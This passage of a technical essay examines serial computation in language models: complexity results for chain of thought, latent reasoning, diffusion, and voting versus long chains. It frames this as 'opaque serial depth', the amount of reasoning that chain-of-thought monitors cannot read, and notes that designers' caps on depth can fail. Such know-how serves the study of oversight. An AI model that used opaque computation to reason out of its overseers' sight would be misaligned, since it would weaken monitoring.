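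In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that models reasoned better without written steps when their initial training had made them better at predicting text. Some changes to the network's design also helped. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence that the two abilities improve together.

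### How this fits with a fixed depth

These gains far exceed the growth in depth. If horizons doubled every year until GPT-5.5, models from GPT-4's time had horizons well under a minute. Astra's horizon is probably at least 15 minutes, so horizons have grown more than fifteenfold, while depth has at most doubled, according to OpenAI.

This is consistent with the theorems, which limit what a network of fixed depth can do on problems of unlimited length. A mathematics problem that fits on one page has a limited length, so the theorems don't rule out a network with a hundred or so layers solving it. Earlier models apparently used only a small part of their depth. The link with text prediction supports this, since a better-trained network can do more with the same number of layers.

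Human time is also a poor measure of serial depth. A person adding a thousand numbers at two seconds each needs more than half an hour, but a circuit that adds pairs in parallel needs only ten rounds. A student may spend most of 40 minutes trying one approach after another, while a network might pursue several at once or recognize the type of problem from its training. A 40-minute horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model performs 40 minutes' worth of consecutive steps.

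Still, parallel work and memory probably don't explain everything. Astra also did much better than earlier models on tasks designed to need serial reasoning, such as following a chain of lookups in which each answer is the key to the next. For these tasks, the order of the layers matters as well as their number. To name the mother of the person who sang a song, a network has to identify the singer, then look up the mother. If it identifies the singer in layer 40 but stores facts about people's parents in layer 30, it can't look up the mother in that pass because layer 30 has already run.

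Running the same layers more than once, as Astra reportedly does, would give the model another chance to do the second lookup, so it could help more than the modest increase in depth suggests. Raschka points out that this extra computation happens before the model produces the next token, and that using a larger model would have a similar effect.

A designer can cap an agent's serial depth by preventing it from writing out its reasoning, but the cap doesn't determine how hard a problem the agent can solve. Under the same cap, a later model with the same number of layers may solve problems the designer assumed would need pages of written reasoning.

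## How chain of thought adds serial depth

A model that writes before it answers can do more serial computation than one forward pass allows. In each pass, the last layer's output determines a token, which the first layer receives as input in the next pass. All the layers can then work on a result that took all of them to produce. After T tokens, the longest chain of operations is about T times as long as in a single pass.

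Reading text doesn't add serial depth the way writing it does. Liu and colleagues compare the two for a model with 96 layers and a text of 32,768 tokens. In training, the model processes the whole text at once, which takes 96 serial steps if we count one per layer. Writing the same text takes 32,768 × 96 = 3,145,728 steps, because the model can't start on a token before finishing the previous one.

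A single token carries only about 17 bits back to the first layer in a model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, such as the mixture-of-experts model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues measured. Lookup tables could shorten the chain if each step passed only those 17 bits to the next. But every later pass can read all the earlier tokens, so a thousand tokens can hold up to 17,000 bits of intermediate results, far too many for a table.

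### What a chain of a given length can solve

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's abilities depend on the number of tokens it writes before answering. For an input of length n, the main results are:

| Tokens written | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n |
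| Proportional to n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one read-through, and possibly more |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

Tracking the five cups is an example of the third row. A machine with 120 states, one for each arrangement, can follow the shuffles as it reads them, and a transformer can do the same by writing down the arrangement after every shuffle. With about n² tokens, a transformer can also decide whether a route exists between two stations in a rail network.

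These results assume numbers with log n bits of precision. The constructions for the last two rows also need small changes to the standard transformer, such as attention that gives equal weight to all the best-matching tokens.

Chains of about log n tokens are even weaker than the table suggests. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that, under similar assumptions, such chains add nothing beyond TC0, because a parallel machine can check every possible chain at once. Suppose the input has a million symbols and the model writes 20 tokens, each a 0 or a 1. There are about a million possible chains, and processors can simultaneously check whether each token in each chain is the one the model would have written after the tokens before it. Exactly one chain meets this test, and it contains the answer. The whole procedure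 needs only slightly more depth than one pass of the model.

With a vocabulary of 151,936, though, 20 tokens can form about 10^103 different chains. That number is still polynomial in the length of the input, since the vocabulary doesn't grow, but nobody could check that many chains. So in practice, even a short chain can add depth that parallel guessing can't replace.

### One gate per token

Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing about T tokens, if T is polynomial in the length of the input. Their example is a circuit with two inputs and two gates. The first gate reverses input 1, and the second is an AND gate that takes input 2 and the first gate's result. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the model first writes 1, the opposite of input 1. In the next pass it looks up input 2 and the token it has just written.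 Both are 1, so it writes 1 as the answer.

In this construction, the position encodings, which are numbers that mark each token's place in the text, also specify the next gate's type and where to find its inputs. Attention fetches the two values and the feed-forward network applies the gate. The wiring depends on the length of the input, so each length needs its own encodings.

This construction uses one token per gate, whether the gates form one long chain or run in parallel, so the number of tokens matches the circuit's total work and may be far greater than its depth. A wider transformer can do more per token. Li and colleagues prove that each token can do the work of a TC0 circuit if the list of numbers for each token can grow polynomially with the input length n and the numbers have log n bits of precision.

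They tested the theory by training small transformers to combine permutations of five objects, the same task as tracking the cups. One version wrote down each intermediate arrangement and read it back. Another had to output the same arrangements at matching places in the input, but couldn't read them back. Comparing the two shows whether the written steps help only by giving the network more to learn from. The training budget was 64 million examples. Only the networks that read back their own steps solved the task well. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than picking one of the five objects at random.

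Chain of thought also gave a large advantage on repeated squaring and the circuit value problem, especially in networks with few layers. Adding numbers modulo 7 is easy to do in parallel, and shallow networks could do it on moderately long inputs without chain of thought.

### A machine run in five tokens

The proof that polynomially many tokens are enough to solve every problem in P uses a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads one cell at a time. At each step, a fixed rule uses the symbol in that cell and the machine's current mode to determine what the head writes, which way it moves, and which mode the machine enters next.

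Suppose the tape contains 011, the binary form of three, and the machine has to add one. It starts at the rightmost cell in "carry" mode. In this mode it turns a 1 into a 0 and moves left. When it meets a 0, it writes a 1, switches to "return" mode, and moves right until it runs off the end of the number. The transformer writes one token per step, recording the last three columns of this table:

| Step | Cell | Digit read | Digit written | Move | New mode |
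|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | right | return |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | right | return |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | right | return |

The tape now contains 100, which is four. The transformer never stores the tape as a whole, so at each step it has to work out what the current cell contains. Kolaitis and Sengupta summarize the method in three stages, which look like this for step 4:

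1. Add up the moves so far. The head started at cell 3 and went left, left and right, so it is at cell 2.
2. Find the most recent step at which the head was at cell 2, which is step 2.
3. Read what the machine wrote then, a 0. The original input had a 1 there, so copying from the input would give the wrong answer.

If the machine has not visited the cell before, the transformer reads the original input. A fixed number of layers can do all of this, however long the chain is. A machine that runs for a million steps therefore needs about a million tokens but no extra layers.

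### How long a chain has to be

The constructions show that a certain number of tokens is enough. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved that some problems can't be solved with many fewer. They studied hard attention, a simplification in which each attention head (one of several attention calculations a layer runs in parallel) uses information from a single token instead of averaging over many.

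Under this assumption, deciding whether a string of n bits has an odd number of 1s takes a number of tokens proportional to n. The proof fixes some of the input bits so that the attention heads focus on them. Each result inside the network then depends on only a few of the remaining bits. If the chain is short compared with the input, fixing those few bits for every token in the chain determines the model's answer while leaving most of the input free to vary. But flipping any one of the free bits would change the correct answer, so a model with a short chain can't always be right.

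Multiplying two numbers, finding a median and deciding whether a route exists also need chains of thought whose length is at least proportional to the size of the input. For any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, a transformer needs either no chain or one that grows in proportion to the size of the input.

In experiments on strings of up to 500 bits, Amiri and colleagues found that ordinary transformers could succeed by writing down only about every third running result, but failed with sparser chains.

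Under these bounds, a problem can need a long chain of thought even if it takes few serial steps. Repeatedly combining pairs of bits in parallel gives the parity of 1,024 bits in ten rounds, but a transformer with hard attention needs a chain that grows with every added bit. Ordinary attention can average over many tokens, so in principle it can compute parity with no chain, although trained networks rarely learn to do so on long strings.

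If NC is smaller than P, the number of chain-of-thought tokens needed to solve a P-complete problem must grow faster than any power of log n. A chain whose length is a power of log n has only polylogarithmic serial depth, which would be too little for these problems.

### Learning chains longer than the training examples

The constructions above show that suitable weights exist, but training also has to find them. A useful method should keep working on problems that need longer chains than any in the training data. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, found that this requirement removes most of the theoretical advantage of chain of thought. With a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, a transformer can be expected to learn a chain that extends reliably to greater lengths only for problems in TC0.

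One obstacle is the second stage of the method above, finding the most recent visit to a cell. In a long run, the machine may visit the same cell hundreds of times, and attention has to pick out the last visit from many that look alike. The other obstacle is copying, because the model easily loses its place when a text repeats itself.

Kraus and colleagues get around both by changing what the model writes. They give every cell its own label, called a signpost, and the model records changes instead of values. If a cell started at 0 and the chain records five changes from 0 to 1 and four from 1 to 0, the cell must now contain a 1. The model only has to count the changes and can ignore their order. With an unlimited supply of labels, a transformer can learn to simulate any Turing machine, and the chain grows only in proportion to the machine's running time and the length of its input. A real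 model has a maximum text length, so it needs only half as many labels as that length.

Six-layer transformers were trained on lengths of up to 30 and tested on lengths up to 60. For parity, recording changes worked at twice the training length, while the usual chain of thought failed. For permutations of five objects, signposts worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved the results further. Signposts also helped three existing language models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, when the prompt included examples that used them.

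The negative result relies on an idealized theory of training, in which the learner picks the simplest network that fits all the examples up to a given length. It also concerns reliability at unlimited lengths, so it doesn't rule out a model using its full serial depth on chains like those it trained on. For much longer chains, the number of tokens is only an upper limit on the useful serial work a model can do, because a mistake at one step can make all the later steps wrong.

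### Depth without readable text

Some designs add serial steps without writing anything down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues derived formulas for how opaque serial depth, the serial depth between points that people can read, grows in several of these designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the length of each token's list of numbers, T is the number of tokens, and C is the number of reasoning steps. The last column uses L = 28, D = 2,048, T = 32,768 and C = 10,000, and ignores constant factors.

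| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with readable tokens | L × (log T + log D) | 728 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | about 361,000 |
| Latent chain of thought | L × C × (log T + log D) | about 7.3 million |
| Unreadable persistent memory | No limit in terms of L, T and D | – |

A recurrent network updates its internal state at every token, so a chain of operations can run along the text as well as up through the layers. With L layers and T tokens, the length of the longest chain grows with L + T, not L × T, because the layers overlap in time. While the second layer works on the first token, the first layer can already work on the second token. For 96 layers and 32,768 tokens, the longest chain passes through about 33,000 layer updates. Liu and colleagues count 96 sequential steps per token, which gives about 3.1 million. Their count is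 right if the network finishes each token before starting the next, but the usual stacked design doesn't have to.

Some networks that look recurrent lack this depth. State-space models such as Mamba update their state linearly, so the same shortcut that works for running totals applies to them. Liu and colleagues point out that the main models of this kind therefore remain in TC0 when they answer in a single pass, as transformers do.

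In a latent chain of thought, the model feeds the last layer's list of numbers back into the first layer without choosing a token. The total depth is about the same as in a written chain with the same number of steps, but the model produces no readable token until the answer, rather than one after every pass. Each latent step also passes on much more information, since a list of 2,048 16-bit numbers holds 32,768 bits, compared with about 17 for a token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether researchers could translate these lists into words, which would make the opaque depth far smaller.

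Persistent memory carries information from one query to the next. This doesn't change the opaque depth if the memory consists of notes that people can read. But if it consists of lists of numbers that people can't interpret, the model can read an entry, work on it further and save the result in each query. The opaque chain can then grow for as long as the system stays in use, so any limit on its length has to include the number of queries or saved entries.

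OpenAI's Astra is the closest reported example of these designs among leading models of 2026. It repeats layers, which makes each pass only modestly deeper, whereas a latent chain of thought would add the depth of a full pass at every reasoning step.

### Many iterations with little depth

Diffusion models, which generate most AI images and some text, also run the same network many times. They start with random noise and remove a little of it in each pass until a finished image or text remains. Each pass depends on the result of the previous one, so a run of a thousand passes looks as serial as a chain of thought with a thousand tokens.

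Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, it isn't. If one pass of the network is in TC0, then every problem that the diffusion model can solve with high probability is also in TC0, even if the model makes infinitely many passes. The proof uses an existing result about how quickly diffusion converges. After K passes, the difference between the model's output distribution and the correct one is at most

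c × (d × (log K)³ / K + ε × √(log K)).

Here c is a constant, d is the dimension of the set of correct outputs (roughly, the number of independent ways they can vary), and ε is the network's average error in estimating how to remove the noise. If d stays bounded as problems get larger, and ε is small enough, some fixed number of passes makes the model right more than half the time. A fixed number of TC0 passes can itself be computed in TC0.

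The last step removes the randomness. It runs many copies of the model in parallel from different random starting points and takes the majority answer. If each copy is right two-thirds of the time on any 100-bit input, then with about 1,250 copies, some fixed choice of starting points gives the right majority answer on every such input. The proof doesn't show how to find that choice, so the theorem uses a version of TC0 that allows a different, possibly hard-to-find circuit for each input length.

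The theorem doesn't apply if the network is bad at removing noise or if its designers trained it for another purpose. Repeated passes could then carry out any computation, as in a recurrent network. The theorem may also fail if the dimension of the correct outputs grows with the problem, as it might for long texts, but that alone wouldn't mean the model could solve inherently serial problems.

Experience with real diffusion models fits the theorem. Liu and colleagues cite results in which image quality stopped improving after about 300 passes, and in which a text model predicted text about as well with 32 passes as with 1,024. Some models need only one to four passes after further training to shorten the process.

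The number of passes a model makes and the serial depth a problem requires are therefore different quantities. In 1,024 passes of written reasoning, a transformer can evaluate a chain of 1,024 gates, each of which needs the result of the one before. A diffusion model that meets the theorem's conditions can take just as long to make 1,024 passes on a problem that a fixed, smaller number of passes would have solved.

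## Long reasoning against many short attempts at equal cost

An operator with a limit of 128,000 tokens per problem can have a model write one chain of thought that long or eight separate chains of 16,000 tokens each. The total work is roughly the same, but the single chain has about eight times the serial depth because the shorter chains don't build on one another. The operator also needs to get one answer from the eight chains, most simply by majority vote, which keeps the most common answer.

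### Why a vote over shallow computations is shallow

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proves that for one task, a vote over short chains can't replace a long chain. The input is a network of n points that consists of two separate pieces of identical shape. The model must identify which of two target points lies in the same piece as a given starting point, so random guessing is right half the time.

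A transformer with a fixed number of layers can always decide whether two points in a graph are connected by searching the graph step by step in one chain of polynomial length. If the operator instead limits each chain to a constant number of tokens, say 20, and takes a majority vote over any polynomial number of chains, then for infinitely many graph sizes the vote is barely more reliable than a coin flip on at least one graph. This result assumes that TC0 circuits can't solve the same problem, which theorists widely believe but haven't proved.

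The proof shows that if the vote did succeed, the whole procedure would fit into a TC0 circuit:

1. A TC0 circuit can compute one forward pass. It can also compute 20 passes in a row, because 20 times a constant depth is still a constant.
2. Separate copies of this circuit can compute all the chains side by side. More chains make the circuit wider but no deeper.
3. A majority gate counts the votes in one step.
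4. The model picks its tokens partly at random, but a fixed set of random numbers can replace this randomness, by the same argument as for diffusion models.

The result would be an ordinary TC0 circuit for the task. With a little more wiring, it could decide whether any two points are connected, which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem shows only that a vote over chains fails when the chains are all short and can't build on one another. Deciding whether two points are connected is not an inherently serial problem. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformers can do it in a single pass if the number of layers grows like log n, so a parallel machine whose processors share intermediate results can solve it quickly.

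### Guessing at every junction

The theorem compares constant length with polynomial length, and most real cases lie in between. Mirtaheri and colleagues studied these intermediate cases with a simplified model in which each step of a chain looks up the neighbors of one point.

Suppose the network consists of two separate lines of 100 points each, with the points listed in random order. Following the line from the starting point takes at most 99 lookups. A chain limited to 49 or fewer lookups is right exactly half the time, because some pair of neighboring positions must remain unexamined on both lines, and the lines could cross over there without changing the result of any lookup. Taking a majority vote among short chains doesn't help, because a majority of random guesses is also right only half the time.

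Mirtaheri and colleagues studied "bridge" graphs, in which a short route and a long route connect each junction to the next, and a chain can only look up points it has already come across. Suppose there are 20 stretches between junctions, each with a 10-step route and a 20-step route, so the shortest path is 200 steps long. A chain limited to 200 steps has to pick the short route on every stretch, and its chance of managing this is about one in a million even if it never turns back by mistake. A single chain of 600 steps is long enough to explore every route. They proved that the number of short chains needed for a vote grows exponentially with the number of stretches, even if each chain can be almost 1.5 times as long as the shortest path.

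They concede that nobody has proved that transformers are restricted in this way, but their experiments suggest that something similar happens. They trained small four-layer transformers on bridge graphs with up to five stretches. Models trained on records of a full search, including the wrong turns, always reached the target. Across graph sizes, those trained only on shortest paths succeeded as often as random guessing at each junction would, and they never reached the target on the largest graphs. Drawing more samples helped only as much as repeated guessing would.

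Three existing language models with about 32 billion parameters behaved similarly. Their accuracy rose noticeably above chance only after around 1,000 tokens, many of which they used to describe their approach. Voting over more chains achieved almost nothing when the chains were shorter than that, but began to help when they were longer.

### Longer chains on ordinary problems

Longer reasoning usually helps on ordinary problems too, though few are as strict as these graphs. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason for as many tokens as the prompt requests. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.0003 points for every token above or below the requested length. When it solved mathematics problems using between 512 and 3,600 tokens, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the length, so each doubling added about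 the same number of percentage points. Longer reasoning helped less on questions that mainly tested general knowledge.

The way an operator enforces a length also affects accuracy. An earlier method cut the model off at the limit, or added the word "Wait" if it was about to stop too soon. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, the model trained to plan for its limit was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than the earlier method.

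*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared parallel and sequential reasoning using the same number of tokens. It tested five open models on two sets of problems from AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, and one set of graduate-level science questions. In the parallel version, a model wrote three, six or nine separate answers of up to 4,096 tokens each. In the sequential version, it wrote the same number of answers one after another, reviewing its earlier reasoning each time.

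The sequential version scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons, with one tie and one narrow loss. The largest gap was 76.7% against 30.0%, for Qwen3-235B on AIME 2025 with six answers. The average advantage was about 19 percentage points on the competition problems and 4.5 on the science questions.

The 4,096-token limit probably accounts for much of this. Competition problems often take more reasoning than that, so some of the separate chains may have run out of tokens before reaching an answer, while the sequential version could use up to 36,864. The results are strong evidence against splitting a budget into chains that are too short to finish, but weaker evidence on whether to split it when each chain has enough tokens.

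Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested a task that needs no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, and has to add up the numbers for a list of words. Without a chain of thought, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably handle more than about six words. With a chain of thought, DeepSeek-R1 handled more than 100 and GPT-5 handled 2,176.

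Sinha and colleagues also sampled many direct answers from Gemma 3 12B, using as many tokens in total as one chain of thought, and took the majority answer. Voting improved accuracy only slightly, leaving it well below the accuracy with chain of thought.

Adding a list of numbers is in TC0, so one forward pass could do it in principle, and the complexity limits don't explain this result. Sinha and colleagues therefore added a task that theorists believe lies outside TC0, multiplying a long series of two-by-two matrices. Without a chain of thought, the models couldn't reliably multiply even two matrices, which a shallow circuit can also do. Written steps helped here because the models had never learned to do these calculations in one pass, though their depth allowed it.

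### Where a single chain stops improving

Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Sharma and Chopra. They trained a model to write several chains at once and then read them all before answering. The table shows the percentage of AIME 2024 problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter version solved. The column for one chain gives the original model's result, without this training.

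| Total token limit | 1 chain | 2 chains | 4 chains | 8 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 23.5 | 27.1 | 18.1 | 7.9 |
| 16,000 | 26.1 | 29.2 | 30.2 | 22.3 |
| 32,000 | 28.3 | 34.8 | 38.1 | 35.0 |
| 64,000 | 27.1 | 35.8 | 43.3 | 41.5 |
| 128,000 | 27.4 | 25.0 | 36.7 | 48.1 |

A single chain stopped improving beyond 32,000 tokens, while eight chains kept improving up to 128,000. The special training wasn't essential, since a plain majority vote over eight chains of 16,000 tokens from the original model scored 41.0%. A version with 7 billion parameters scored 52.7% with one chain of up to 128,000 tokens and 68.8% with a vote over eight chains.

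The top row of the same table is consistent with Sharma and Chopra's results. Splitting 8,000 tokens among eight chains leaves about 1,000 for each, and accuracy falls to a third of what one chain achieves. The best number of chains rises with the budget, from two at 8,000 tokens to eight at 128,000. One would expect this if a chain needs a certain length to have a real chance at solving a problem but gains little from much more.

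The token limits are maximums, so the model could stop earlier. The column for one chain may be flat partly because the model had already given its answer. Eight chains would then have used far more tokens than one chain under the same limit.

Wen and colleagues attribute the plateau to what they call tunnel vision, in which early mistakes commit a model to a poor approach. To test this, they had the model continue from the first 100 to 1,600 tokens of chains that had ended in wrong answers. The longer the flawed opening, the less often the model recovered, even with plenty of tokens left.

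A long chain also has more steps at which the model can make an error. If each step is right 99% of the time and the model never corrects itself, it has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. Errors can also lead to more errors. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into a conversation's history, ordinary models made more mistakes later on, and larger models were no more resistant. Models trained to reason before answering were not affected.

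In *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025), Dinardi, Yamamoto and colleagues had three models answer 400 AIME questions five times each. With DeepSeek-R1, 85.0% of attempts were correct. Always choosing the longest of the five attempts lowered accuracy to 78.2%, while choosing the shortest raised it to 89.0%, almost the same as a majority vote. The other two models showed the same pattern, though on programming problems the differences were small and inconsistent.

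A model may write more because it is already having trouble with the question, so making it write less would not necessarily make it more accurate. Dinardi and colleagues found more words such as "maybe" and "wait" in the longer answers, even when comparing two correct answers to the same question.

Some researchers are trying to make very long chains of reasoning more stable. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) proposes that the model keep only a changing selection of its earlier thoughts in working memory.

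### Checking answers instead of counting them

A majority vote works only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and makes one particular mistake 30% of the time. With enough votes, that mistake is almost certain to outnumber the right answer. If a program can recognize a correct answer, one correct attempt is enough, and 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one.

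The bridge graph with 20 stretches shows how large this difference can be. A chain limited to 200 steps finds the target about once in a million attempts and otherwise guesses. A vote would need about 200 billion chains to be right two-thirds of the time, because the rare successes have to outweigh random variation in the guesses. Anyone can check a path that reaches the target, so an operator could instead look for such a path and guess only if no chain finds one. This method could reach the same accuracy with about 425,000 chains, which is still far more work than one chain of 600 steps.

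Programming problems often come with a few example inputs and outputs, which provide a quick but imperfect way to check a program. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, had five inexpensive models each write three programs for each of 100 problems. At least one of the three was correct in 457 of the 500 cases. Choosing the program that passed the most examples yielded a correct program in 453 cases. Letting the same model read all three and choose yielded a correct program in only 376, fewer than the 419 that the models solved with a single attempt.

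Much of the judge's poor result came from the many cases where it failed to name a program. When Yang and colleagues submitted the first available program in those cases, the total rose to 437. The examples were still better than the judge at telling good programs from bad ones. They also used no tokens, while the judge needed tokens to read and reason.

The mathematics problems had no examples to test against. A model judge with the same safeguard picked the right answer in 186 of 292 cases, and a majority vote did so in 182. The difference could easily be due to chance.

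Even a perfect checker can't select a correct answer that no chain has produced. A model needs about ten attempts on average for a problem it solves one time in ten, and about 10,000 for a problem it solves one time in 10,000. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once a model has solved the easy problems, each further one often takes exponentially more computation. Best-of-n follows the same pattern, since every extra bit of optimization doubles the number of draws. More serial steps can avoid this extra computation if they make each attempt more likely to succeed.

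### Many chains that are each long

Recent systems combine serial and parallel computation. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one for competitive programming, built from a model with 36 billion parameters. The model writes a program and then judges it eight times. Unless all eight verdicts are positive, the model revises the program using one of the criticisms. Up to 16 such sequences run in parallel, each for up to 16 rounds, and the system submits the program with the most positive verdicts.

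They tested it on 456 hard problems:

| Method | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One program, no checking | about 60,000 | 34% |
| Separate programs, best one chosen | 160,000 | 45% |
| One program, repeatedly revised | 160,000 | 49% |
| One program, repeatedly revised | about 500,000 | 55% |
| 16 sequences of revisions | 7.6 million | 61% |

Revision beat separate attempts at every token budget that Zhang and colleagues compared, because each new version could use criticism of the last. The gains from revision leveled off at around 500,000 tokens. Running 16 revision sequences instead of one then added six percentage points but used about 15 times as many tokens. Different sequences led to different strategies, which further revision of a single program apparently did not.

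The model's ability to judge programs limited the system's performance. In a separate test with eight programs per problem and no revision, the system solved about 48% of problems, but with a perfect judge it would have solved 54%.

Revision works less well without useful criticism. Yang and colleagues had two models review and correct their own answers after a first attempt of up to 131,072 tokens, and accuracy in mathematics and programming barely changed. On everyday digital tasks in simulated apps, pausing every two steps for a self-review lowered one model's score from 78 to 55 out of 160. These tasks also limit parallel attempts, since an agent that has changed something in the app can't simply discard the attempt and start another. The models could only compare several plans and carry out one, which didn't raise average accuracy either.

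Extra attempts don't always make up for a weaker model. In the same study, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 of 60 mathematics problems with one answer each, for about 10 cents per problem. The best of the cheaper models solved 52 by writing three answers and judging them, for about 18 cents per problem.

### What an equal number of tokens hides

Two methods with the same token limit may use very different numbers of tokens. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics tests, judging three answers with the best of the cheaper models cost 17.6 cents per problem. Revising one answer under the same limit cost 9.6 cents, largely because the model could approve its first answer and stop.

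A token also takes more computation late in a long chain. Attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the chain's length. In every layer that attends to the whole text, one chain of 128,000 tokens needs about 8.2 billion comparisons, while eight chains of 16,000 tokens need about 1 billion in total. The rest of the network does the same work per token in both cases, so the difference matters most for very long chains. Zhang and colleagues report that a single training step took around four hours on 256 chips when answers averaged about 100,000 tokens, which was one reason they divided the reasoning into shorter pieces.

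Long reasoning and many short attempts differ most in elapsed time. A model must finish each token in a chain before starting the next, but it can write separate chains at the same time. Wen and colleagues found that writing 16 chains at once on one chip took less than twice as long as writing one chain of the same length. Most of the time goes into fetching the model's parameters from memory, and one fetch can be used for all 16 chains. A single chain with as many tokens as the 16 combined would therefore take at least eight times as long as writing the 16 in parallel.

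Operators can save more time by stopping all the chains as soon as one finishes. Wen and colleagues' system does this, then reads the chains and answers. With eight chains, it solved 48.1% of the AIME 2024 problems this way, compared with 42.5% when it waited for every chain to finish.

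## Why a time limit does not limit total work

A time limit caps serial depth, but it caps total work only if something else fixes the number of processors. In T steps, serial depth can't exceed T, but P processors can do up to P × T units of work. For example, Wen and colleagues' system took less than twice as long to write 16 chains of thought at once as to write one, so a limit on elapsed time would have restricted both runs almost equally.

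The optimization gained from the extra processors depends on whether attempts build on one another. Suppose an agent has an hour, and each processor takes a minute to produce and score one plan. With P processors, the agent can score 60 × P plans. If the plans are independent draws, picking the best gives about log2(60 × P) bits, so doubling either the processors or the deadline adds one bit. If each round instead starts from the best plan of the previous round, every round can add up to log2 P bits.

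| Processors | Plans scored in an hour | Bits from independent draws | Most bits if each round builds on the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 6.9 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 60,000 | 15.9 | 598 |
| 1,000,000 | 60 million | 25.8 | 1,196 |

Few problems have nearly as many bits to gain as the last column shows. The delivery route with eight stops, for example, has only 14.3. But the deadline is the same in every row.

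A time limit does cap the work of a single machine that is already running at full capacity. *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) timed best-of-n on a system that draws images one at a time on one chip. One image took 46.5 seconds and ten took 469, so a five-minute limit would allow six images on one chip and twelve on two.

A deadline limits how much work each person in a competition can do, because each contestant has only one brain. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that a Google DeepMind system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad within the contestants' 4.5-hour limit. The year before, the company's systems had needed two to three days of computation. The 2025 system explored several possible solutions at once, so the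 shorter time doesn't show that it did less total work. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the Olympiad's president said that the organizers could not verify how much computation the AI systems had used.

### Faster steps

A limit in seconds doesn't fix serial depth either, unless the hardware stays the same. If each of P parallel processors carries out f dependent steps per second, then t seconds allow a depth of f × t and a total work of P × f × t.

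Adding processors does little to raise f. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ThreadWeaver* that more hardware can't easily speed up a single chain of thought. Faster chips and smaller models can speed it up. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the faster a model produces tokens, the more it can reason in the same time. A one-minute limit allows a chain of 3,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second, and 30,000 at 500 tokens per second.

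A designer who wants to cap depth should therefore count steps instead of seconds, as Rivest did with squarings in the time-lock puzzle.

### Charging an agent for thinking

A designer could penalize thinking instead of setting a fixed limit on it. Kinniment proposes this in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*. An embedded agent's thinking is a physical process in the world it acts on, such as a program running on a chip, so the agent's goal can refer to that process. If every plan the agent examines lowers its score a little, the agent does best by stopping at a plan that is good enough. It is still a maximizer, but the score it maximizes includes the penalty for searching. Kinniment suggests that such an agent might therefore have no reason to make itself less mild.

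Her example is a machine that prints tickets for a fee. Each ticket shows a random number from 0 to 1. The player can print as many tickets as they like, but only the one with the highest number pays out.

Suppose the best ticket so far shows u, and another costs c. The next ticket beats u with probability 1 − u, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − u)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more ticket is therefore (1 − u)²/2. The player should stop once this is less than c, which happens when

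u > 1 − √(2c).

With c = 0.02, the threshold is 1 − √0.04 = 0.8. A player holding a ticket worth 0.8 has a one-in-five chance of drawing a better one, and the improvement averages 0.1. Another draw is therefore worth 0.02 on average, which equals the price of a ticket. Finding a ticket above 0.8 takes five draws on average and costs 0.10. That ticket is worth 0.9 on average, so the player is left with an average of 0.80 after costs.

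Now suppose that 1,000 machines can each print a ticket at the same time, and that the player pays 0.02 per round however many machines run. The highest of n random numbers averages n/(n + 1), so the first round yields about 0.999 on average. A second round would typically add less than 0.001, so the player stops after one. If the player paid 0.02 per ticket, the same round would cost 20, for a prize that can't exceed 1.

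A player who pays per ticket and has time for only one round should print six.

| Charge | Tickets printed | Average best ticket | Total charge | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 per ticket, one at a time | 5 on average | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 per ticket, one round of six | 6 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| 0.02 per ticket, one round of 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 20 | −19 |
| 0.02 per round, 1,000 machines | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

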